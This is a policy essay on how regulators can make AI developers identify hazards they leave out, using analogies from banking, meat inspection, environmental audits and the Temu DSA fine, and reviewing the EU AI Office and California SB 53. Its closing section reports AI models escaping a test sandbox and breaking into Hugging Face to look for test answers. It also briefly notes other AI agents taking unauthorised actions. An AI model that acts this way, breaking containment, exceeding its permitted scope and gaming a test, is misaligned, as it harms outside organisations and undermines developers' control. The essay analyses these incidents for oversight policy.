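They recommend higher fines for firms that did not investigate. Since a regulator may not be able to observe the investigation, they suggest three indirect signs of it. The first is how the regulator caught the firm. In their example, 70% of the investigating firms that get caught are caught through revealing documents, compared with 20% of the others. A low fine for cases with documents and a very high one for cases without them can then make the expected fine equal the harm for both groups. (The paper gives these fines as one-third of the harm and eight times the harm, but the sums balance only if the first is one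 and a third.)

The second sign is disclosure. A regulator can offer a lower fine to a firm that reports what it found, but the firm might then report small problems to distract from large ones. This seems to have happened under a 1995 EPA policy that waived the punitive part of a fine if a firm found a violation through systematic auditing, reported it within 10 days and promptly fixed it. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) found that the violations firms reported were mostly minor compared with those the agency found itself.

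The third proposal, "inverse negligence", comes closest to the penalty F in the calculation. The regulator imposes an extra fine if it finds a harm that the firm would have fixed if the firm had known about it. A firm that investigates never pays this fine, because it fixes such harms. To apply this to AI, a regulator would need to estimate roughly what a fix would have cost and show that a reasonable search would have found the hazard.

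American states have tried gentler incentives, such as keeping a firm's self-audits confidential or waiving penalties for violations that the firm reports. Guerrero and Innes compared toxic pollution from industries across states between 1989 and 2003. They found that confidentiality and limited immunity tended to reduce pollution by encouraging audits, whereas sweeping immunity increased it because firms had less reason to prevent pollution. Waiving penalties for every hazard that AI developers report could similarly give them less reason to prevent hazards.

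Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, found a similar problem when companies are liable for wrongdoing by their employees. Monitoring deters some misconduct, but it also exposes the misconduct that still happens, which the company must then pay for. They call these the "perverse effects" of strict liability and show that a company will sometimes avoid monitoring altogether.

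One proposal sets a high standard penalty, with a large reduction for companies that monitor properly and report what they find. A company that monitors properly but misses something in good faith also gets the full reduction. Companies that get the reduction still pay the harm divided by the chance of detection when a company monitors and reports. This gives them a reason to prevent harm as well as detect it.

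Suppose a wrong does $10 million of harm and good monitoring reveals half of all such wrongs. The reduced penalty is then $20 million. If the government would discover only a quarter of the wrongs that a company found and concealed, the standard penalty must be at least $80 million, or concealment would be cheaper on average. For an AI developer, the equivalent of monitoring its staff would be testing a model. The court would have to judge whether the testing was good enough, which Arlen and Kraakman accept is costly.

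### Banks that estimated their own risks

Banking offers unusually good evidence of what companies do when a higher estimate of their own risk costs them money. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let a bank use its own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. The bank needed more capital if its estimates were higher.

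Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied loans from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 German banks in their sample, 45 chose to use their own risk models. Supervisors had to approve the models one loan portfolio at a time, so each of these banks had some loans under the new rules and others whose models were still awaiting approval. The banks estimated the chance of default for both groups, but the estimates affected their capital requirements only for loans under the new rules.

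A company might borrow from two banks in the same year, with one loan covered by the new rules and the other not yet covered by them. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year, so their estimates should have been similar. But estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the bank's capital requirement.

The low estimates were also wrong. For loans under the new rules, banks estimated an average default risk of 1.8%, but actual default rates ranged from 2.1% to 3.0% a year. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06% would default, and 0.53% did. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed 76% more capital, or another €34.7 billion, for the unsecured part of these loans.

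Banks underestimated risk most on apparently safe loans, where a small reduction in the estimate saved the most capital. Banks with less spare capital also gave lower risk estimates for the same borrower. Yet banks charged higher interest on loans under the new rules, which suggests that they knew these loans were risky.

Behn and colleagues stress that their paper is not about outright fraud. When a portfolio moved to the new rules, banks did not suddenly lower their estimates for existing loans, a change supervisors would have noticed. The problem was greater for new loans. The interest rates do not fit very well with one innocent explanation, which is that the bank with the most optimistic model wins the customer, so its error is the one that enters the records.

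The law had already named default as the harm and required banks to estimate its probability, and supervisors had checked the models. Naming a harm in an AI statute would therefore not guarantee an honest assessment of it. The comparison is limited because these banks underestimated a familiar risk rather than overlooking an unknown one. A bad estimate is also much easier to expose with records of hundreds of thousands of loans than with a few AI models and a catastrophe that has not happened.

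### Reasons to look anyway

Legal pressure could make a company search for hazards even without a special penalty for not searching. Under negligence law, a company can be liable for more of the harm if a court finds that a reasonable developer would have tested for the hazard. Britain's general duty, which puts the burden of proof on the company, creates stronger pressure to search. But if hardly any developers search for a certain kind of hazard, a company that doesn't may seem reasonable.

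A disaster would also damage a developer's reputation. Arlen and Kraakman count such losses as part of the punishment, so the government can set a lower fine if the company will also lose money in the market. The threat of reputational damage gives a developer more reason to look for harms that people notice and can trace to one company than for slow or scattered harms. Publishing a hazard can also damage the developer's reputation immediately, whereas the disaster may never happen.

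Business customers can demand evidence before they buy. A hospital might refuse a model that nobody has tested on patients with kidney disease. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a strictly liable firm may want to publish even bad news if customers can use it to prevent accidents, as when patients avoid a side effect by taking a drug with food. A developer might likewise warn the hospital to check certain doses. But customers mainly protect themselves, and a bank that buys a chatbot has little reason to ask whether the chatbot could help somebody make a virus.

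Insurers could reward companies for searching for hazards before harm occurs by charging lower premiums to those that test thoroughly. They can compare many clients and may notice a hazard that one company missed. However, a policy covers losses only up to a limit and may exclude catastrophes. Insurance can also weaken the incentive to search, since the insurer pays for harm that the company would otherwise pay for.

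The calculation leaves out the company's employees, many of whom care about more than its profits. *Battle for our Souls* (Arlen and Kornhauser, 2022) bases its theory of corporate liability on psychological evidence that people care about others, and that a law can deter by expressing social condemnation as well as by imposing penalties. An engineer who suspects a deadly hazard may insist on testing for it regardless of the budget. A clear legal duty to identify hazards would strengthen that engineer's case.

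According to an analysis for the California Assembly, a group that included current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter in June 2024 accusing AI companies of having "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

SB 53 protects whistleblowing by employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a developer may not stop these employees from disclosing information if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is endangering public health or safety, or has broken the statute. The statute requires the danger to come from a catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster adds that these employees must receive a notice of their rights every year, and that a whistleblower is entitled to monthly updates on the company's investigation. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, according to Steptoe, another law firm. The legislature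 removed contractors from these protections, although developers often use outside testers.

Whistleblowers make it riskier to conceal a hazard, but they can only reveal what somebody knows. A possible leak raises R, the share of the harm that a company bears if it knew about the hazard, much more than it raises r, the share it bears if it never looked. Protecting whistleblowers could therefore make a cynical company more reluctant to search, unless not searching is itself a violation, in which case an employee can report that the company cancelled a test.

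### When companies list everything

If a company can avoid a penalty for omitting a hazard by adding a sentence to a document, it has a reason to name every conceivable hazard and investigate none of them. It could copy hundreds of entries from a public catalogue of AI risks into its framework in an afternoon. If one of those hazards later caused a disaster, the company could point to the entry to show that it had listed the hazard.

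Since 2005, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required companies listed on American stock exchanges to include a section on risk factors in their annual reports. A 1995 statute also protects these companies from some lawsuits over their forecasts if they include meaningful warnings. The companies therefore face a similar temptation, because their lawyers have good reason to add a warning and little reason to remove one.

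*The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that annual reports became longer, more repetitive and less specific between 1996 and 2013, with more boilerplate. Three of the 150 topics identified, including risk factors, accounted for nearly all the growth in length.

The warnings do carry some information. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures* (Campbell et al., 2014) found that companies facing greater risk disclosed more risk factors, and that companies gave more space to the types of risk they faced. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) found that investors reacted more strongly to reports with specific warnings, and that these warnings helped analysts assess risk. In 2020 the SEC told companies to put generic risks under a separate heading at the end of the risk section, and to add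 a short summary if the section exceeded 15 pages.

Whether AI developers list too many hazards or too few probably depends on what they must do about each one. If listing a hazard requires no further work, a company can protect itself with boilerplate. If every entry requires a full assessment, as accepting a systemic risk does under the European code, the company has less reason to pad the list, but it also has a reason to leave out doubtful hazards. A regulator could reduce both problems by requiring only a little work on each candidate at first, such as a specific account of how the harm could happen and a quick test. The company would have to do a full assessment only if those gave it reason to worry. Otherwise, it would have to record its reasons for stopping.

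## How can a regulator challenge a hazard that a company left out?

Suppose an official notices that a developer's framework does not cover the risk of the model giving hospitals wrong drug doses. Whether the official can make the developer address that hazard depends on the regulator's legal powers. Some regulators can keep a company from operating until it has done so, while others can act only if the company breaks its own promises or makes false statements.

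### Six grounds for a challenge

Safety laws give a regulator six main grounds for acting on a hazard that a company left out. The table lists them roughly in order of strength. Stronger grounds let the regulator require more of the company while having to prove less first.

| Ground | Who must prove what | What the regulator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before operation | The company must persuade the regulator that it has identified the hazards and controls them | Enough to doubt the company's argument |
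| A duty to achieve safety, whatever the company wrote | The prosecutor must prove that the company exposed people to a risk. In Britain, the company must then prove that it did everything reasonably practicable | That the danger was real |
| A standard for the assessment | The regulator must prove that the assessment fell below the standard | What the company assessed, and what a competent company would have found |
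| An order to reassess or to add a hazard | The regulator must give a good reason to look again. The company must then justify its conclusion or change it | New evidence about the hazard, which need not concern this company |
| Independent testing | The regulator must show that the law entitles it to test, and then has to find the hazard itself | How to get access to the product, and what to test for |
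| Liability for broken promises and false statements | The regulator must prove what the company wrote, and that the company acted differently or that the statement was false | What happened inside the company |

A power to withhold approval gives the regulator a strong way to challenge an omission, because the company bears the cost of delay. The operator of a British offshore platform cannot start production until the regulator accepts its safety case, so an official who suspects a gap can withhold acceptance and ask about it. If the law instead imposes a duty to achieve safety, it hardly matters whether the company's document listed the hazard, but prosecutors tend to use that duty after an accident.

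If the law sets a standard for the assessment, a regulator can challenge an omission earlier but needs more proof. British employers, for example, must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment. To show that an assessment falls short, an official needs evidence that a competent employer would have included the missing hazard. An order to reassess is easier to justify, because the regulator is only asking the company to look again. But the company may reach the same conclusion, so the order's effect depends largely on what the regulator can do next.

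Testing can reveal a hazard that no one has documented, but a test result alone does not oblige a company to act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 countries without a frontier developer. It found that almost every body set up to evaluate AI lacked the power to act on its findings. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

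If a company is liable only for breaking its own document or making false statements, its safest course is to write nothing. A developer that never mentioned drug doses has neither promised to test them nor misled anybody about them. The regulator could win only if the developer had made a broader claim, such as that it had assessed every serious risk to the public.

### The beef plants that considered E. coli unlikely

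In 2002, American meat inspectors relied on an order to reassess. The US Department of Agriculture requires each meat plant to analyse its hazards and plan controls for those that are "reasonably likely to occur". A hazard meets this test if a prudent operator would control it, either because it has occurred before or there is a reasonable possibility that it will. A plant that judges a hazard unlikely need not plan a control for it, so one early judgement can leave a deadly microbe out of the rest of the plan.

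Many beef plants had made that judgement about E. coli O157:H7, a strain of bacteria that can cause kidney failure, especially in children. The strain was already well known. Four children had died in an outbreak that investigators traced to hamburgers in 1993, and since 1994 the department's Food Safety and Inspection Service had treated raw ground beef containing the strain as unfit for sale.

In an October 2002 Federal Register notice, *E. coli O157:H7 Contamination of Beef Products*, the Service told plants that handled raw beef to reassess their plans. It cited newer studies that had found the bacteria in cattle much more often than scientists had expected. A Colorado company had also recalled about 19 million pounds of beef that summer.

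Under the notice, each plant still decided for itself whether to include the hazard in its plan, but it had to consider the new evidence and keep documents that supported its conclusion. Inspectors could withhold the Service's mark of inspection, which is a severe sanction because a plant cannot sell meat without it.

The Service could reopen the analysis at every plant using general evidence about cattle, without showing that any particular plant was contaminated. Naming a specific microbe also made the inspectors' job easier, because asking how a plan deals with that microbe takes less expertise than judging whether the whole plan is complete.

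According to the Service's figures, the share of ground beef samples that tested positive fell from 0.78% in 2002 to 0.30% in 2003. The reassessments probably contributed to the drop, but the recall had also given plants and their customers reasons to improve.

An AI regulator could use the same method when one developer or laboratory discovers a problem that many models may share. If researchers found that models tended to conceal their mistakes during long tasks, the regulator could direct every developer to reassess whether its own models did so. The method works only after somebody has recognised the hazard. It can also be slow, as nine years passed between the hamburger outbreak and the notice.

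### Temu's risk assessment

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a regulator can penalise a company for a poor assessment as well as for the harm that follows. Very large platforms must "diligently" identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks of their services. In May 2026 the European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to do so, then the largest fine under the Act (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*).

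The Act already lists illegal content, including offers of illegal products, among the risks a platform must consider, so Temu had assessed this risk, but badly. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the company's 2024 assessment used general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu itself. It seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. It also failed to examine properly how Temu's recommendations and paid influencers could spread illegal products.

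The influencer example comes closest to a hazard that a company left out. The Act requires platforms to consider the design of their recommender systems but does not mention paid influencers. Catalina Goanta, a scholar at Utrecht University, told Jahangir that the Commission had never acknowledged influencer marketing as a risk factor of this kind before. A company can therefore breach the Act by overlooking a cause of harm that the Act does not name, at least if the Act names the resulting harm.

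The Commission had to prove that the assessment was inadequate, and it gathered much of its evidence without Temu's help. An independent organisation, posing as a customer, bought chargers and baby toys on the Commission's behalf. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that could choke a child. Customs officers and product-safety authorities supplied more data. The Commission also sent Temu two formal requests for information in 2024. BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, filed complaints in May 2024 and later published its own tests, which found toys with up to 240 times the legal limit of certain harmful chemicals.

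Temu told Jahangir that the fine was disproportionate and that the decision concerned its first assessment, not its current systems. Two Temu companies had appealed by August, according to Tar and Crofts' *Temu companies appealing €200m EU fine* (2026). The Commission still required an action plan, which it accepted on 26 October. Temu promised an analysis specific to its own platform and must produce an interim risk assessment within four months (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026).

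On 17 November the Commission also took the provisional view that Temu's safeguards are inadequate, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*. Temu had identified toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk categories but did not give them priority for physical checks, according to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026). At the start of December 2026, the fine was under appeal, the new assessment was not yet due and the finding on safeguards was still preliminary.

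The case is encouraging for those who want regulators to challenge weak assessments, but it has taken a long time. The Commission sent its first request in June 2024, and the interim assessment is due in February 2027, about 32 months later. A frontier developer would have replaced its models several times by then. The evidence was also unusually easy to collect because testers could buy the products and count the failures, which they can't do for AI catastrophes.

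### Banks that must hold extra capital

Bank supervisors can respond to a missing risk without proving that the bank broke a rule. Pillar 2 of the Basel II rules requires each bank to assess all its material risks, including those that the minimum capital requirements leave out, and to work out how much capital it needs. A supervisor then reviews the assessment. The EU's Capital Requirements Directive requires supervisors to impose an additional capital requirement if a bank faces risks that the minimum covers inadequately or not at all.

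Interest rate risk is a standard example. A bank may fund 20-year fixed-rate loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. If rates rise, it has to pay depositors more while its income from the loans stays the same. The minimum capital requirements do not cover this risk for ordinary lending. If the bank's own assessment ignores it, the supervisor can estimate the risk, compare the bank with similar ones and set an extra capital requirement. If the extra requirement is 0.5% of risk-weighted assets (the bank's total assets, adjusted for how risky each is), a bank with €100 billion of these would need another €500 million in capital.

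The supervisor must give reasons for its decision, and the bank can challenge them. But the supervisor does not have to wait for a loss or show that the bank acted in bad faith. It can respond in proportion to its doubts by requiring the bank to hold a little more capital or a lot more. A regulator whose only serious power is to ban a product may hesitate to use that power against a hazard that might not exist.

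An AI regulator could ask for something similar. If a developer had not examined whether its model gives safe drug doses, the regulator could limit the model's release to hospitals, or require closer monitoring, until the developer had tested the doses. The comparison is not exact, because capital absorbs a loss whatever caused it, while most AI safeguards work against only one kind of harm. For example, a filter that blocks questions about viruses does not prevent the model from giving a patient with kidney disease the wrong dose. Slower release and broad monitoring are more like capital because they can protect against many kinds of harm.

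Supervisors still have to use their powers. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after higher interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not made it fix the known ones quickly enough.

### The EU AI Office's powers

The AI Office can use several of the six grounds, but it does not approve models before release. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models, including the Article 55 duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that are designed to escalate and are backed by fines.

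The Office can demand documents and information under Article 91. It could ask a provider which candidate risks the provider rejected and why. This would help because the code of practice does not expressly require a reason for each rejection.

Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A qualified alert from the Scientific Panel, outside experts who advise the Office, can also lead to an evaluation.

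Article 93 lets the Office require a provider to act. The Office can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. In extreme cases, the Office can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The Commission has settled cases this way under the Digital Services Act. For example, the marketplace AliExpress avoided a fine in 2025 by accepting binding commitments.

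Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that deliberately or negligently breaks the rules. The maximum fine is the same for refusing information or access, although Christoph gives a lower figure. A provider that refuses to reveal what it left out therefore risks as large a fine as one that breaks other rules.

The Office bears the burden of proof throughout. To fine a provider for omitting dosing errors, it has to show that Article 55 required the provider to assess them. The provider could reply that such errors are not "specific" to the most advanced models and so do not count as systemic. The Office could more easily challenge the omission of one of the four specified systemic risks, because signatories have already accepted that those risks count.

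The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) suggests a broad reading of the large-scale harm that providers must address. Its examples include threats to fundamental rights, alongside the code's four compulsory risks. A court would not have to follow a press release, but a provider that had ruled out discrimination might want to review its reasons.

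The code also gives the Office a less confrontational option. Signatories must consider information about risks from the Office or the Scientific Panel. An official could therefore send every signatory a study of dosing errors, much as the meat inspectors told plants about new research on cattle. The signatories would have to consider the study when listing candidate risks, though they could still decide that the risk was not systemic.

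Companies that haven't signed the code, such as Meta, have no such commitment. According to Christoph, the Commission warns them in its guidelines to expect more requests for information. There is also a temporary gap for older models, because providers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

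### The AI Office's first four months

WSGR Data Advisor reports that the Office described "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool, and that it can use formal powers if the talks do not resolve its concerns. A dialogue can work well for a missing hazard, because a company may accept a friendly suggestion that it would have fought in court. However, the public usually cannot see what an official asked for or whether the company agreed.

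The Office soon used its formal powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. The requests went to more than 30 recipients, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

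On 11 September, a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and a Commission spokesman replied that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office wrote to the companies because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a summary of the report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Its questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

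Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act regulates models that companies place on the European market, and a model that escapes during testing may not yet be on any market. If that argument succeeded, the Office would have trouble challenging a company that had left internal testing out of its search for hazards.

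The Office's only known formal steps against developers have been requests for information. No public account describes an order to add a hazard. The subjects of the October requests fall within cyber offence and loss of control, which every signatory must already assess. So the Office has not yet shown how it would handle a risk missing from a provider's list.

The Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. That is roughly one person for each company that received a request in August, although only some of those companies have models with systemic risk. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Scientific Panel adds 60 independent experts, and the Office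 has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on testing. These experts can help judge an omission, but most have other jobs.

### California, New York and a federal bill

California relies almost entirely on the weakest ground in the table. The text of SB 53 in AGORA allows only the attorney general to sue for penalties of up to $1 million, and it gives no official the job of deciding whether a framework leaves out a risk.

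One of the violations is failing to publish a "compliant" document, and the attorney general could use that word to challenge an omission. A framework must manage catastrophic risk, so the state could argue that one covering biological weapons but ignoring cyberattacks is not compliant. A court would have to decide whether that argument is right. It works only for hazards within the law's three routes to harm, so the attorney general could not act against a framework for omitting wrong drug doses.

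ARI, an American advocacy group that supports stronger AI rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the statute has neither a systematic way to check compliance nor a minimum standard for what companies promise. ARI says a developer could comply by writing that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. That may be an overstatement, since a document with no real account of thresholds or safeguards might not comply. ARI's stronger objection is that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its document.

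California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers, and the public can also report incidents. Developers normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the statute does not let the office order a new assessment or test a model. Companies can also black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years, which at least preserves evidence for a later investigation.

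The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed would have given the state a stronger ground for challenging an omission. According to ARI, it required companies to have reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. A company that had overlooked a covered risk could not have used its own document as a defence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53 and removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

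The amended Act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates a dedicated regulator. According to Hochul's announcement, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess large developers and publish annual reports, and developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. The office can also make regulations to carry out the Act. If a company fails to file required reports or makes false statements, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

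New York's office will not approve frameworks before companies release their models, and the Act gives it no express power to add a hazard to a framework. Its regulations might still require developers to explain more of their reasoning. The office's parent department also supervises banks and insurers, so it has long experience of questioning companies about risks they are reluctant to discuss.

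Anthropic has proposed a different arrangement at the federal level. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), reported that under the bill the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws, although Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and that it would revise it.

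The bill would let the government stop a model, which neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act does. But the government would struggle to meet the bill's standard of proof for a hazard that the company never examined. It would have to find the hazard and show that it could cause a catastrophe and that the catastrophe was imminent, probably with much less access to the model than the company has. A danger that might take a year to develop could fail to qualify as imminent, however serious it was.

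Requiring the government to go to court before it bans a model protects companies. An official who can ban a model on suspicion could do so for political reasons or out of excessive caution, and a company might lose its market before anybody corrected the mistake. A legislature could keep the court requirement for bans and still let the regulator order a new assessment on weaker evidence, since an unnecessary assessment does far less damage than an unnecessary ban.

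### Does the regulator know enough to object?

One reason to make companies identify their own hazards is that governments know too little to list them. A regulator may also know too little to notice what is missing from a company's list. If so, its power to challenge omissions will have little effect, and companies will in practice decide which hazards count.

The strength of this objection depends on what the regulator has to prove. A regulator that must show an assessment fell below a legal standard needs to know what a competent developer would have found, while one deciding whether to withhold approval needs only a reasonable doubt that the company has not answered. A bank supervisor is in between, because it needs a defensible estimate but can keep the consequences modest. It is also usually easier to notice a gap in an assessment than to search for the hazards oneself. An official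 who could not have designed a test for dosing errors can still ask a developer with hospital customers what it did about such errors.

Regulators can also compare companies. If four of five developers assess whether their models might sabotage the research they assist with, an official can ask the fifth why it doesn't. The AI Office is well placed to do this because it receives documents that competitors never see. But comparison won't reveal a hazard that every company left out, and developers may share omissions because they have borrowed from one another's frameworks.

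Outside evaluators can find hazards that no company has listed. Schwab and colleagues report that in ten evaluation runs, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, recorded 19 events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A regulator needs to understand such results but does not have to run the tests itself. But qualified evaluators are scarce, as Christoph points out, and many have trained or worked with the people whose models they test, so they may overlook some of the same hazards as the developers.

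Whistleblowers can tell the regulator where to look, which may save months of work, but they can report only what somebody already suspects. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with providers, and another for companies that build products on those providers' models.

Incident reports can reveal a hazard that nobody suspected. For example, a hospital pharmacist may notice a run of strange doses before the developer or the regulator has thought of the problem. However, the report has to reach someone who can act on it. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). According to a Euractiv headline, OpenAI notified the EU under the Act, so his complaint may have been about the speed or detail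 of the notification.

Incident rules can also have thresholds that exclude the most useful warnings. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared SB 53 with the AI Act and identified gaps, including no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. Ten hospitals that each caught one wrong dose might therefore report nothing, even though together they had found a serious fault.

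A regulator can examine how a company searched for hazards even if nobody has recognised the hazard it missed. It can ask who took part, which versions of the model they tested, what tools the model could use and when they stopped testing. Officials can see that a test was never run without knowing what it would have found. If a developer sells to hospitals but tested its model only on general medical questions, the AI Office could find this out through an Article 91 request and then decide whether to run the missing test itself.

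## How did California's law fare in its first year?

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and most of its early tests involved OpenAI. A watchdog group accused the company of breaking its safety frameworks in February and again in September. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers, and the law did not require OpenAI to report it. By early December, no court or state agency had publicly found that OpenAI had violated SB 53.

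### Who decides what a framework means?

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning it might facilitate significant harm through hacking. The framework requires safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Since SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, releasing the model without the safeguards could violate the law.

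OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", but said the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex had clarified the meaning. According to that report, the safeguards were necessary only if a high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability.

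Critics disputed both parts of this reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks by itself. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relies on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

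SB 53 has no procedure for settling such a dispute before a release. No agency approves a framework, so no official had agreed with OpenAI on what the sentence meant. A court could decide only if the attorney general sued, and his office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Meanwhile, OpenAI acted on its own interpretation, and customers were already using the model.

Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it, and a judge might do the same here if the question did reach a court. That would be reasonable, since OpenAI could easily have written a clearer sentence. Courts are also reluctant to penalise anyone under an unclear rule, but a company that wrote the rule itself has a weaker claim to that protection.

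OpenAI could have avoided the problem by amending the framework before the release and publishing its reasons, as SB 53 allows. The Midas Project could then have criticised the change but not called it a violation. Instead, OpenAI explained the sentence in a report about one model, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the company was clarifying an old promise or replacing it with a weaker one. If companies can do this without consequences, they have a reason to write vague frameworks and decide what they mean once they know what a model can do.

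Under the law, no official could tell OpenAI before the model went on sale what the company's promise required. A different list of harms would not have settled the argument, because California's list already included cyberattacks and OpenAI had identified the model's hacking ability as a hazard.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to be isolated from the open internet, but they got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared AI models. According to OpenAI's account in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to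 the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

The attack involved hundreds of AI agents and lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began the state's later lawsuit. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later.

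*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the incident below SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incidents" that developers must report to the Office of Emergency Services.

| Critical safety incident | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury | No, because it did not involve the theft of weights and nobody was hurt |
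| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | No, because the known damage was nowhere near 50 deaths or $1 billion |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable, but apparently not in the state's view |

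The fourth kind is the only one that does not require actual harm. It applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The state could have argued that the exclusion did not apply, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. But the state would also have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI, and getting past a technical barrier is not obviously deception.

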